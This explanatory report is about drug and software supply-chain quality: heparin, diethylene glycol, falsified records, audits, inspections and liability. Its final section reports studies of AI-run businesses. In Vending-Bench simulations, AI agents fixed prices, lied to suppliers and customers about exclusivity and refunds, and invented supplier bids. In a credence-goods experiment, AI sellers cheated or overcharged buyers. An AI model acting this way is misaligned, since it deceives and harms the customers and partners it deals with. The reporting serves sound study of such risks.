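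The FDA could not establish that contaminated heparin had caused any particular death. It analyzed 94 reports of deaths from the first three months of 2008 and judged heparin a "probable or likely" cause of three. This meant that the patient had reacted within an hour and was unlikely to have died of anything else. But the FDA did not know whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin. It knew whether the heparin was contaminated in only 12 of the 94 cases, and in seven of those 12 it was clean. Only 13 of the 94 reports included a lot number.

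Many of the patients were also very ill with diseases that could have caused the same symptoms. A total therefore depends on which dates, brands and symptoms someone includes and how much evidence of a cause they require.

Another approach is to compare the number of reports with the usual level. According to GAO's monthly figures, about 11 deaths a month were reported among heparin patients from February to October 2007, which would make 55 over five months. From November 2007 to March 2008 there were 197, or 142 more than expected. The excess is not an estimate of deaths from OSCS, because the figures include duplicates and publicity probably led doctors to report deaths they would otherwise have put down to disease. Some deaths may also have gone unreported.

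The evidence that OSCS caused the allergic reactions is much stronger, because investigators could compare groups of clinics and test the vials. They could be fairly sure what caused the outbreak as a whole, even though they couldn't say what had killed a given patient.

### Diethylene glycol keeps killing people although a test exists

Adulterated heparin passed because routine tests could not detect the substitute. Laboratories can detect diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent used in antifreeze and brake fluid, but it still gets into medicines. Suppliers sometimes substitute it for glycerin or propylene glycol, the more expensive liquids that form the base of many syrups. The body converts diethylene glycol into an acid that damages the kidneys.

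In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The liquid contained 72% diethylene glycol, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. It killed 107 people, many of them children, and Congress began to require companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it.

That company had chosen the solvent itself, but in later cases the poison could come from a supplier. *Cough syrups* reports that at least 80 children died in Haiti in 1995 and 1996 after a local manufacturer made fever syrup with contaminated glycerin. The FDA issued guidance on testing glycerin after more deaths in Panama in 2006. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* counts at least 15 major outbreaks on six continents since 1937.

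In 2022, more than 300 children, most of them under five, died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*. Manufacturers in India had made contaminated cough syrups, though some reports said suspect syrups in Indonesia were made locally. A Gambian study, *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*, found that children who had taken any of four syrups were more likely to develop kidney injury. Laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland confirmed the contamination.

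Children who are given cough syrup are already ill, so their parents and doctors may mistake the first signs of poisoning for the illness and keep giving the syrup. By the time the kidneys fail, it may be too late to save the child. In many of the outbreaks, more than 70% of the affected children have died.

A test helps only if someone runs it on the right container. Suppose a factory receives 50 drums labeled as glycerin and one contains diethylene glycol. If the staff test five drums at random, they will miss the bad one 90% of the time. To be reasonably safe, they have to test every drum or every batch of finished syrup. A factory that relies on the supplier's certificate may not test any.

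A supplier who adulterates an ingredient does not need a substitute as sophisticated as OSCS if the buyer does not test it. Some national regulators also lack the money and staff to check what factories and importers do. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials*, published in December 2025, describes low-cost tests that staff can run outside a laboratory on ingredients and finished syrups. These tests may do little to change a factory that does not want to find contamination. They would be more useful to an importer or hospital, which has a stronger reason to look for it and could check the syrup without relying on the factory.

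### When the factory falsifies its results

Even when a factory runs a good test, someone can mislead buyers by changing the result. The FDA relies mainly on drug companies to test their products and report problems, according to the news organization ProPublica. In 2023 the agency banned two Intas Pharmaceuticals factories in India from shipping drugs to the United States, partly because workers had manipulated test records to hide bad results. Inspectors also reported that employees had poured acid on quality documents so that nobody could review them, according to Schulman and Kellermann.

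A hospital could not have discovered the manipulation from a certificate, because a bad batch's certificate would have looked like a good one's. Inspectors found it by visiting the factories. But in 2022 GAO reported that the FDA had not inspected 61% of foreign plants in the previous five years, according to Schulman and Kellermann. The FDA inspected about a third of India's nearly 600 sites in 2024.

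After the FDA found the manipulation, it exempted Intas's version of bupropion, an antidepressant, from the ban. The agency grants such exemptions to prevent shortages. It has reported testing this version only once since then, and the sample passed. ProPublica had the drug tested and found that it dissolved more slowly than the brand-name version and other generics. Intas says that its bupropion is safe and equivalent to the brand-name drug, that it has improved its factories with outside help, and that it no longer makes bupropion for the US market.

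ProPublica found that over about a dozen years the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients made at banned factories. The FDA said it believed these drugs were safe because it had required extra testing and outside consultants. Extra testing is a reasonable condition if an independent laboratory does it, but if the factory does it, buyers are again relying on the people whose records the FDA had found untrustworthy.

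### Does price competition make generic drugs worse?

Generics are copies of brand-name medicines that other companies may sell after the original maker loses its exclusive rights. They account for about 90% of US prescriptions and have saved patients a lot of money. A 1984 law made them much easier to approve. *Prescription for Trouble* (Ball, 2025) argues that the law created a market in which everyone assumes quality is adequate and manufacturers compete on price.

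Ball, who studies manufacturing at Indiana University, distinguishes a drug's design from how a factory makes it. Two companies can follow equivalent designs, but one may use trained staff and good ingredients while the other uses faulty equipment and careless suppliers. Pharmacists and patients cannot see the difference, so the careful company gets little reward for spending more, as in Akerlof's market.

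Ball and In Joon Noh tested this idea with colleagues in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025). The FDA treats where each drug is made as confidential, so they extracted the factories' identification numbers from a large database of drug labels. They then used FDA approval numbers to link the factories to reports of serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays. They compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, the same form (such as a tablet) and the same route into the body.

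Generics made in India had over 50% more serious adverse events than matching generics made in the United States. The difference was concentrated in older drugs. This fits the theory about price competition, because prices and profits usually fall as a generic gets older.

The matching rules out some alternative explanations, such as Indian factories making riskier types of drugs than American ones. But the researchers measured reports of harm, and the FDA does not verify these reports or establish that the drug caused the harm. Doctors and patients choose whether to report, while manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. A manufacturer that passes them on diligently can therefore look worse than one that does not.

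Ball replies that random errors in the reports would tend to hide a difference between countries, not create one. That is true of random errors, but errors that differ between the two groups can create a difference. Suppose matching drugs from both countries harm patients equally often, but people report 6% of the cases involving Indian drugs and 4% of those involving American ones. The Indian drugs would have 50% more reports even though they were no worse. The result also depends on how well the researchers could adjust for the number of people taking each drug. The study is a good reason to test older generics, but it cannot show how many of them are defective.

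### What independent tests have found

Several organizations have tested medicines already on the US market. Their results appear to conflict because they chose drugs in different ways and counted different things as problems.

| Testing program | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA surveillance since 2018 | Fewer than 650 tests of drugs and ingredients | About 94% passed |
| University of Kentucky since 2020 | Hundreds of thousands of samples of about 350 medicines | About 10% of medicines failed a first screening |
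| Defense Department, early results | Part of a project on more than 40 drugs | 10–15% rated high risk |
| Defense Department, June 2026 | 25 drugs from 359 suppliers | 72% rated green, 15% red |
| ProPublica | 11 samples of three drugs | Two had irregularities |

The FDA tests drugs it has some reason to worry about, so the failure rate for all drugs could be lower than the 6% it found. But its testing program is very small. From 2018 to 2024, the FDA reported only two tests of the heart medicine metoprolol, although dozens of companies have approval to sell metoprolol or bupropion. In the Defense Department's project, two of 18 versions of metoprolol received a red rating because they dissolved slowly. Someone who picked two of those 18 at random would have missed both red versions 78% of the time.

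At the University of Kentucky's hospital, the chemist Robert Lodder uses light to record a chemical profile of each sample and looks for batches that differ from the rest. The hospital removes suspect drugs from its supply while he studies them. A difference doesn't prove that a drug is faulty, and he cleared some drugs after a second look, but he was worried enough about 20 to report them to the FDA. Because the method compares batches, it is also likely to miss a fault that every batch shares.

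ProPublica reports that the screening cost less than 0.01% of the hospital pharmacy's drug budget. At that rate, screening a $2 million delivery of medicines would cost under $200. A small hospital would spread the cost of equipment and staff over fewer drugs, but hospitals could share a laboratory and pool their results, as Lodder has proposed.

The Defense Department's project began in 2023, after military doctors worried that some generics were not working properly. A drug can get a red rating for contaminants, the wrong dose or dissolving at the wrong speed. Ratings vary a lot by medicine. None of the seven versions of magnesium sulfate was red, while four of the 12 versions of tacrolimus were. Tacrolimus stops transplant patients from rejecting the new organ, and both too little and too much can be dangerous. Clark-Joseph says the project found no correlation between price and quality.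 If so, paying more would not get buyers better drugs, but they could switch to better suppliers without necessarily spending more.

A drug can get a red rating without being substandard. Clark-Joseph wants the ratings to help buyers choose the cleaner of two drugs even if both are within the legal limits, so a red rating and a pass on the FDA's tests could both be correct for the same drug.

Clark-Joseph also has a financial interest. He co-founded Valisure, the commercial laboratory that does the Defense Department's tests, and he asked senators to support a bill that would build this kind of scoring into military purchasing. Valisure also did ProPublica's tests, so ProPublica's results are not an independent check on the military's. Schulman, whose article presents some of the military results, has published research with Valisure's other founder.

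Valisure found a problem with tacrolimus that the FDA had already recognized. It reported that Intas's capsules dissolved up to three times faster than the brand-name drug. The FDA had said in 2023 that Intas's version might not have the same effect as the brand, though doctors could still prescribe it. Intas says the drug is safe. The agreement suggests that Valisure's method can detect a real problem, but the test results that ProPublica published came after the FDA's conclusion.

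An older case is better evidence that outsiders can find problems the FDA has missed. In 2007 the consumer advocate Joe Graedon urged the FDA to investigate a generic version of bupropion sold by Teva. Another laboratory had found that the generic dissolved faster than the brand-name drug, and patients had complained of headaches, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Five years later, after sponsoring its own study, the FDA announced that the generic was not equivalent to the brand-name drug. Teva withdrew it from the US market.

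### The FDA's case against routine testing

Janet Woodcock, who led drug safety at the FDA for many years, told ProPublica that a "huge, huge majority" of US drugs are fine. She said the agency lacked the resources for more testing, and that random tests were the wrong way to maintain quality and training and better manufacturing work better. There is a good argument for this, because testing a few tablets reveals little about the next batch, while running a factory well improves every batch.

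Douglas Throckmorton, another former FDA official, pointed to recalls as evidence that relying on manufacturers works. The Indian company Sun Pharma has recalled its bupropion at least six times since 2016 because it did not dissolve correctly. These recalls show that the company detects some faults, but not how many it misses. The FDA banned the factory from shipping most of its drugs to the United States in 2022.

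The FDA also cites a 2020 study in which it tested more than 250 prescription drugs that are difficult to make and found no problems. If it chose the drugs at random and its tests could detect the faults, a failure rate above about 1.2% is unlikely. If 15% of the drugs had been bad by the FDA's criteria, 250 passes in a row would have been practically impossible, so chance cannot explain the gap between this study and the Defense Department's ratings. The two programs must have tested different kinds of drugs or applied different standards, or one of them made mistakes.

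When the Defense Department proposed its project in 2023, the FDA questioned the methods and the laboratory. One official also said that the military's concerns about drug quality could "undermine confidence in the drug supply." The doubts about methods deserve an answer, which other laboratories could provide by retesting the same batches. The objection about confidence is weaker. Alarming news might lead patients to stop taking medicines they need, but without published results, hospitals would keep buying from the worst suppliers.

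The European Union already requires more testing than the United States. Companies that import medicines from India or China must have every batch tested in a laboratory in the EU before selling it. Government laboratories can also take samples at any time. Retesting makes it much harder for a factory to hide a bad batch by altering its own records, and it can catch damage during shipping. But repeating the old clotting test would not have revealed OSCS. Pew reports that in 2008 companies had to recall heparin products in at least five EU countries as well as the United States.

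## Which safeguards work when buyers cannot inspect for themselves?

A hospital that cannot judge a medicine has to rely on someone who can, such as an auditor or a government inspector. It may also hope that rival suppliers or the threat of a lawsuit will keep the manufacturer honest. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards in real markets, but the case for others is mostly theoretical.

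### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In many industries, a company chooses and pays the auditor who checks it. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories in Gujarat that might pollute heavily must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The regulator depends on these measurements much as a hospital depends on a drug factory's certificate.

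Factories usually paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it would have cost to take and analyze the samples. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the researchers sent independent engineering colleges to measure again, 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Many auditors were evidently making up passing numbers that wouldn't attract attention.

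The researchers put about half of 473 factories under new audit rules for two years. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the cost of the work. Colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

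Under the old rules, about 29% of readings were false passes. The new rules reduced that share by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

In response, average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest factories cut their water pollution. This estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, since those factories had a record of violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, so those slightly above had less reason to spend money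 on improvements.

Rechecking works well against an auditor who cheats routinely. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a second visit, there is an 89% chance that someone will recheck at least one of ten invented readings. But finding a rare bad vial takes far more testing.

The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately. They also argue that the four changes depend on one another. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency even with rechecks.

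Accurate reports are also of little use if nobody acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories, so factory owners had reason to take a bad report seriously. A hospital group that hired its own auditors would need a similar threat, such as moving its orders to another supplier.

### Do surprise inspections find more?

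A factory that knows when an inspector is coming can clean up and hide its records. According to Ball, the FDA has traditionally inspected American drug factories with little or no notice but given factories in India and China weeks or months of notice, partly because its inspectors needed visas and travel arrangements. The FDA then started a pilot program of unannounced inspections in India while those in China were still on hold, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*.

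*Preannounced Regulatory Inspections*, a 2025 working paper by Ball, Zachary Wright, John Gray and In Joon Noh, compared announced inspections before the pilot with unannounced inspections of the same Indian factories during it. The odds of the FDA's worst verdict, "official action indicated", were nearly 250% higher when inspections were unannounced. That verdict means the factory must make improvements.

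Odds are different from probability. If 10 inspections in 100 end in the worst verdict, the probability is 10% but the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Raising the odds by 250% multiplies them by 3.5, to about 0.39, which corresponds to a probability of 28%. In general, if *p*₀ is the probability with notice, the probability without notice is

$$p_1 = \frac{3.5\,p_0}{1+2.5\,p_0}$$

Ball's testimony does not give the share of Indian factories that received the worst verdict when inspected with notice. The FDA (2023) says inspectors typically find more than 90–95% of drug manufacturers compliant. If that share were 5%, the result would imply about 16% without notice, and if it were 30%, the result would imply 60%.

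Comparing each factory with itself rules out many explanations, such as the pilot having included factories that were always worse. But conditions may have changed between the two inspections. During the pandemic, the FDA made only three foreign inspections from March to October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same period before the pandemic (GAO, *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program*, 2022). An analysis led by the economist Emily Cuddy suggests that drug quality may have suffered during this pause (reported in Eglovitch, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, 2023). Some factories may therefore have been worse when inspectors returned, whether or not they gave notice.

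The FDA's choice of factories could also affect the result. According to Pink Sheet's *HHS OIG*, the agency gives priority to factories with warning signs such as recalls or past violations, and poor inspection history was once a criterion for unannounced visits. If the FDA sent surprise inspectors to factories after new complaints, more of those factories would probably fail even with notice, so the comparison would overstate the effect of surprise. But if it chose factories because their last inspection had gone badly, some would do better the next time by chance, and the comparison would understate the effect.

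The FDA planned a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced inspections, according to Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*. Assigning notice at random would resolve most of these doubts. Ball's team also found more serious adverse events from Indian factories that had notice of inspections than from matched American factories that did not. This is weaker evidence about the effect of notice because the factories also differ by country.

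Advance notice of inspections probably still makes a difference, because a factory can hide a lot in a month. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, but it may struggle to do many of them because, according to GAO, it has persistent vacancies among its investigators.

Gies College of Business (2025) describes a study that linked bad inspection results to fewer shortages later. One likely reason is that the worst inspection result forces a factory to fix its problems before they become serious enough to stop production. Strict inspections could in theory have the opposite effect if factories stop production to fix problems.

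Inspectors also have to visit the right place. On a surprise visit to a factory that refines heparin, they might find a clean, well-run plant even though a supplier several steps earlier in the supply chain had adulterated the ingredient.

### Would buyers use quality ratings?

Buyers would benefit more from inspection results if they could see them when choosing a product. Ball has proposed putting a one-to-five-star rating on drug labels. He, Sebastián Villa, Gloria Urrea, John Gray and Michael Ganio tested the idea in another 2025 working paper, *Generic Drug Transparency*.

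Thousands of consumers and pharmacists compared drugs on a screen. When the labels showed only the country of manufacture, people strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese and Indian ones and slightly preferred them to Canadian ones. When the labels also rated quality in stars, the rating mattered more than the country. People preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada, but if all the drugs had five stars, they still preferred the North American ones.

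These results suggest that people use country as a rough guide to quality and pay less attention to it when they have better information. Such information would help a careful factory in India, which buyers might otherwise reject along with its careless neighbors. It would also let manufacturers compete on quality as well as price.

The paper had not been peer reviewed when Ball described it, and people may choose differently on a screen than when they buy. A hospital purchasing manager with a fixed budget might accept a three-star version to save money. Patients often have no choice of manufacturer, and if everyone wanted the five-star version, its maker might not be able to produce enough.

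The experiment also did not test whether the stars were accurate, and people would probably have followed a wrong rating just as readily. Ball suggests basing the ratings on risk scores that the FDA already has, including those it uses to choose factories for inspection. These scores may be useful, but they are not tests of the pills in the bottle. Manufacturers would also have a strong incentive to score just above the cutoff for five stars, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just within the pollution limits.

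### How an honest competitor changed a drug market

Buyers may also learn about quality if they can compare a doubtful product with one they know is good. *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied this in rural Uganda, where families often buy malaria medicine from small private shops. Most people diagnose malaria from the symptoms, without a test, so if the medicine does not work, it may be fake or the patient may have had a different illness.

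The researchers worked with Living Goods, a nonprofit, and its partner BRAC. In 49 of 99 villages, chosen at random, a saleswoman began going door to door with authentic medicine at 20–30% below the local price. About a year later, trained shoppers bought medicine from the ordinary shops in both groups of villages, saying it was for a sick uncle. The researchers scanned six pills from each of 93 shops with a handheld laser device that compares a pill's chemical profile with that of an authentic one.

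In villages without a saleswoman, 37% of the shops that had the medicine in stock sold at least one pill that failed the test. Customers could not easily have avoided these shops. Fake and authentic medicines sold at similar prices, and when ten people inspected the packages and pills by eye, their judgments explained only 3% of the variation in quality.

The share of shops selling fakes was less than half as high in villages with a saleswoman as in villages without one. The shops' average price was also about 16% lower, and households were about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest shop sold fakes. Local shops did not sell the saleswomen's brand, so they had not simply restocked with it. Some of the difference may have come from shops that stopped selling malaria medicine, but the study was too small to measure this reliably.

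The researchers explain the improvement with a model of how customers learn. Suppose a shop's customers and the saleswoman's customers have the same illness. If it is not malaria, neither seller's medicine will cure it, and customers learn nothing about quality. If it is malaria and only the saleswoman's customers recover, the shop's medicine must be bad. Without the saleswoman, the shop could have blamed the failure on a wrong diagnosis. Her presence therefore gives a shop that wants to keep its customers more reason to stock authentic medicine.

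The saleswomen offered both better medicine and lower prices, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers also did not test the shops' medicines before the saleswomen arrived. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, but there were 80 shops in the comparison villages and 55 in the villages with saleswomen. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the estimated fall in the number of shops selling fakes from 63% to 46% and made the estimate less certain.

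An ordinary competitor might not have the same effect. In Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues' model, two profit-seeking shops may both sell fakes because neither gives customers a good product for comparison. A hospital group that tested every batch of its own version of a drug might do what the saleswoman did. But customers must also be able to see a difference in the results. An honest competitor to SolarWinds would not have exposed the Orion backdoor this way, because both companies' software would have seemed to work.

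### Can a buyer sue over a fault it cannot see?

Software enforced liability in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, but a court usually acts only after a claimant has shown that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. A patient who reacted badly to heparin in 2008 might have struggled even to prove which lot the clinic had used.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, partly over a "Security Statement" that described the company's security practices. In July 2024 the court held that the SEC had plausibly alleged that this statement was misleading about passwords and access controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. The court rejected claims about SolarWinds' other statements before the cyberattack on the company, its December 2020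 reports to investors and its internal controls.

The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, but it fell through, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November the SEC dropped the case and gave up the right to bring it again. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes this as an exercise of its discretion, so the dismissal does not settle whether the Security Statement was true.

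A win for the SEC would not have settled whether SolarWinds owed its customers anything. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that the SEC would have had to show that the company and Brown had deceived investors knowingly, recklessly or negligently. But SolarWinds had published its security statement for customers, nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. A customer who sued over weak passwords would have had trouble proving that they caused the damage, because nobody has established how the intruders got in.

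Some people in the industry feared that the SEC's approach would discourage security officers from recording weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. That worry is reasonable for any rule that punishes companies for what they knew, but less so for a rule that makes them pay for defects whether or not they knew about them.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes this second approach. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

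The directive makes a claim easier to prove when the company holds the evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, presume that the product was defective. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

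Only individuals can claim under the directive. If a faulty infusion pump injures a patient, the patient can sue the manufacturer, but the hospital must use its contract or other laws to recover its own losses. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. If this law had applied to heparin in 2007, the manufacturer might have struggled to use that defense because chemists already had NMR, even though the official standard did not require it.

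The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most products that connect to a device or network, and breaches of those rules may help claimants prove that a product was defective. Under the liability directive, a court can presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A claimant may find it much easier to show that a company failed to provide required security updates than to find the fault in its code. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report serious security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

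### Second suppliers and insurance

A buyer with two suppliers can switch if one fails. When Baxter needed to recall its heparin, the United States could manage without it only because APP could make enough. A buyer with a second supplier can also more easily threaten to take an order away from the first, and can compare the two products.

The value of a second supplier depends on how separate the two are. If each has a 2% chance of shipping a seriously bad batch in a given year, and these risks are independent, both will ship one in the same year 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 years. If half of each supplier's risk instead comes from an ingredient factory they share, the chance that both ship bad batches in the same year rises to about 1%, which is 25 times as high.

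Comparing two brands also may not reveal a bad ingredient if both get it from the same source. A hospital will see similar results from each and may conclude that both are fine. Similarly, a company that ran two different Linux distributions as a precaution could have ended up with the altered version of XZ in both.

Buyers often don't know whether their suppliers share a source, and even a distributor may not know who made a chip's raw materials. An organization that pays extra for a second supplier should therefore ask each of the two for the names of its important suppliers and the right to check them. Otherwise it may be paying extra for the same product under a different label.

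Insurance helps cover the cost of a bad input. An insurer can require customers to take precautions before it sells them a policy. It also sees claims from many organizations, so it may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. But the insurer usually cannot inspect the input either. If it charges the same premium whether customers buy good or bad software, the premium gives them no reason to choose better software.

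Shared suppliers are an even bigger problem for insurers. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of bad software. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If they all use the same program and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other, costing $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but an insurer that collected $120 million a year could survive in the first case and would probably go bankrupt in the second. To avoid bankruptcy, it would have to hold very large reserves, limit its payments or refuse to cover this kind of loss.

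Even an insurance policy that pays in full can't undo a patient's injury, and a company with generous coverage may take less care in choosing suppliers.

### What an independent checker needs

An auditor, inspector, rating agency or court can protect buyers only if someone independent of the seller can eventually find out what the seller supplied. The Gujarat experiment worked because the engineering colleges could measure the pollution themselves. Without a way to check readings, the regulator could not have paid auditors for accuracy.

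Financially independent checkers can still miss a defect if they all rely on the same inadequate test. If the FDA had applied Gujarat's audit rules to heparin in 2007, honest auditors and recheckers could all have run the old clotting test and passed the contaminated drug. A second check is most valuable when it can fail in different ways from the first, as when an independent group reproduces a software build on its own machines. Two AI checkers based on the same model might make the same mistakes.

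Late tests can still be useful, as when SPL's retrospective tests showed how far back the heparin contamination went. Buyers can make later testing possible by keeping a few vials from each lot, or a copy of each software update, with a record of where they used it. If a better test becomes available, they can check what they kept, trace who received any bad product and have evidence for a claim. Even a dishonest supplier that may know how to pass today's test cannot be sure of passing one that chemists develop in five years.

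## What changes when the supplier is run by AI?

At SolarWinds, in the heparin trade and among the chip brokers, people decided what to supply, how to check it and what to tell customers. An AI-run producer is a supplier in which AI systems make most of those decisions. Its customers may still be human-run organizations, which would know as little about their inputs as they do now. But they may lose two protections that human-run suppliers offer. Some people are honest even when they could profit by cheating, and when a factory run by people makes a bad batch, it can usually find someone who knows how it happened.

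### How close are AI-run producers?

Software companies have moved furthest in this direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic did the counting itself and published the result while preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026), so it had a commercial reason to show how much work its product could do. An outside analysis, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, disputed an earlier claim that the share had reached 90%.

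Other companies report that AI writes less of their code. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce has given a similar one (Fortune, 2026). A study in *Science* examined public code rather than companies' own numbers. It estimated that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub, and a smaller share of those from other countries.

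A company can let AI write most of its code without being AI-run. At Anthropic, people still choose the goals, and engineers direct and review Claude's work. But Claude has taken over part of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but engineers still have much more code to check. If an engineer went from reviewing code for two hours a day to eight, each line would get half as much attention, because there would be eight times the code and only four times the review time. A company whose reviewers cannot keep up will be tempted to let AI approve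 more of the code, which would bring it much closer to being an AI-run producer.

AI agents already run a few very small shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a version of Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. The second phase used newer models and better tools and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the shop and that it ran into legal problems.

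By August 2025, Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents made all the business decisions, including setting prices and choosing suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. These businesses show that AI can serve real customers and handle real money. But they resell packaged snacks and novelties, mostly to people who work with AI, so they reveal little about how AI would run a drug factory.

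### Shops that exist only in a simulation

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, which gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending business to manage for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017 on average, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Inc. Claude also fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds. It offered one customer $3.50 back and then reconsidered. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also reports that it avoided paying refunds.

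Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and no longer lied about refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that deceptive negotiation returned, with Fable 5 telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

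Refunds matter here because they are a simple form of liability. A seller that ignores complaints keeps the money but loses information about its own faults. However, no real customer lost anything in these simulations, and a model may treat deception as part of a game, much as a person might bluff at cards. In Project Vend's first phase, by contrast, real customers took advantage of the AI. The real and simulated shops used different models and instructions, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the difference came from the setting, the model or the instructions.

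An AI-run producer will also have to buy inputs. Vending-Bench 2, a later version of the simulation, includes suppliers that are not always honest. Futurism reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did badly mainly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and that in one case it paid before receiving an order specification. A producer that accepts certificates this readily could pass a bad ingredient on to its customers, as Baxter did.

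### AI sellers in a market for credence goods

Buyers of credence goods have more trouble noticing that they were cheated than a snack buyer whose refund never arrived. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied this problem using the same costs and values as Dulleck and colleagues' experiment with students. Four sellers again competed for four buyers, and the standard product cost the seller 2 and the premium one 6. This time the game lasted one round, so sellers had no reputation to protect.

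The AI sellers were all the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some were given no goal, and others were told to maximize their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximize the total earnings of both. Erlei first let AI models play both buyer and seller, in 40 simulated markets for each combination of instruction and safeguard.

| Seller's instruction | No safeguards | Verifiability | Liability |
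|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly cheated | Mostly cheated | Overcharged |
| Maximize own earnings | Cheated | Cheated | Overcharged |
| Be fair to both sides | Mostly honest | Undertreated half the time | Charged honestly 98% of the time |
| Maximize total earnings | Mostly honest | Honest | Overcharged 92% of the time |
| *AI buyers who traded* | *0%* | *0%* | *100%* |

The instructions greatly changed how the sellers behaved, but not always as a manager might expect. A seller that maximizes the combined earnings of buyer and seller has no reason to avoid overcharging, because a higher price only moves money from one to the other. An AI told to "create as much value as possible" might therefore supply products that work but bill for them dishonestly.

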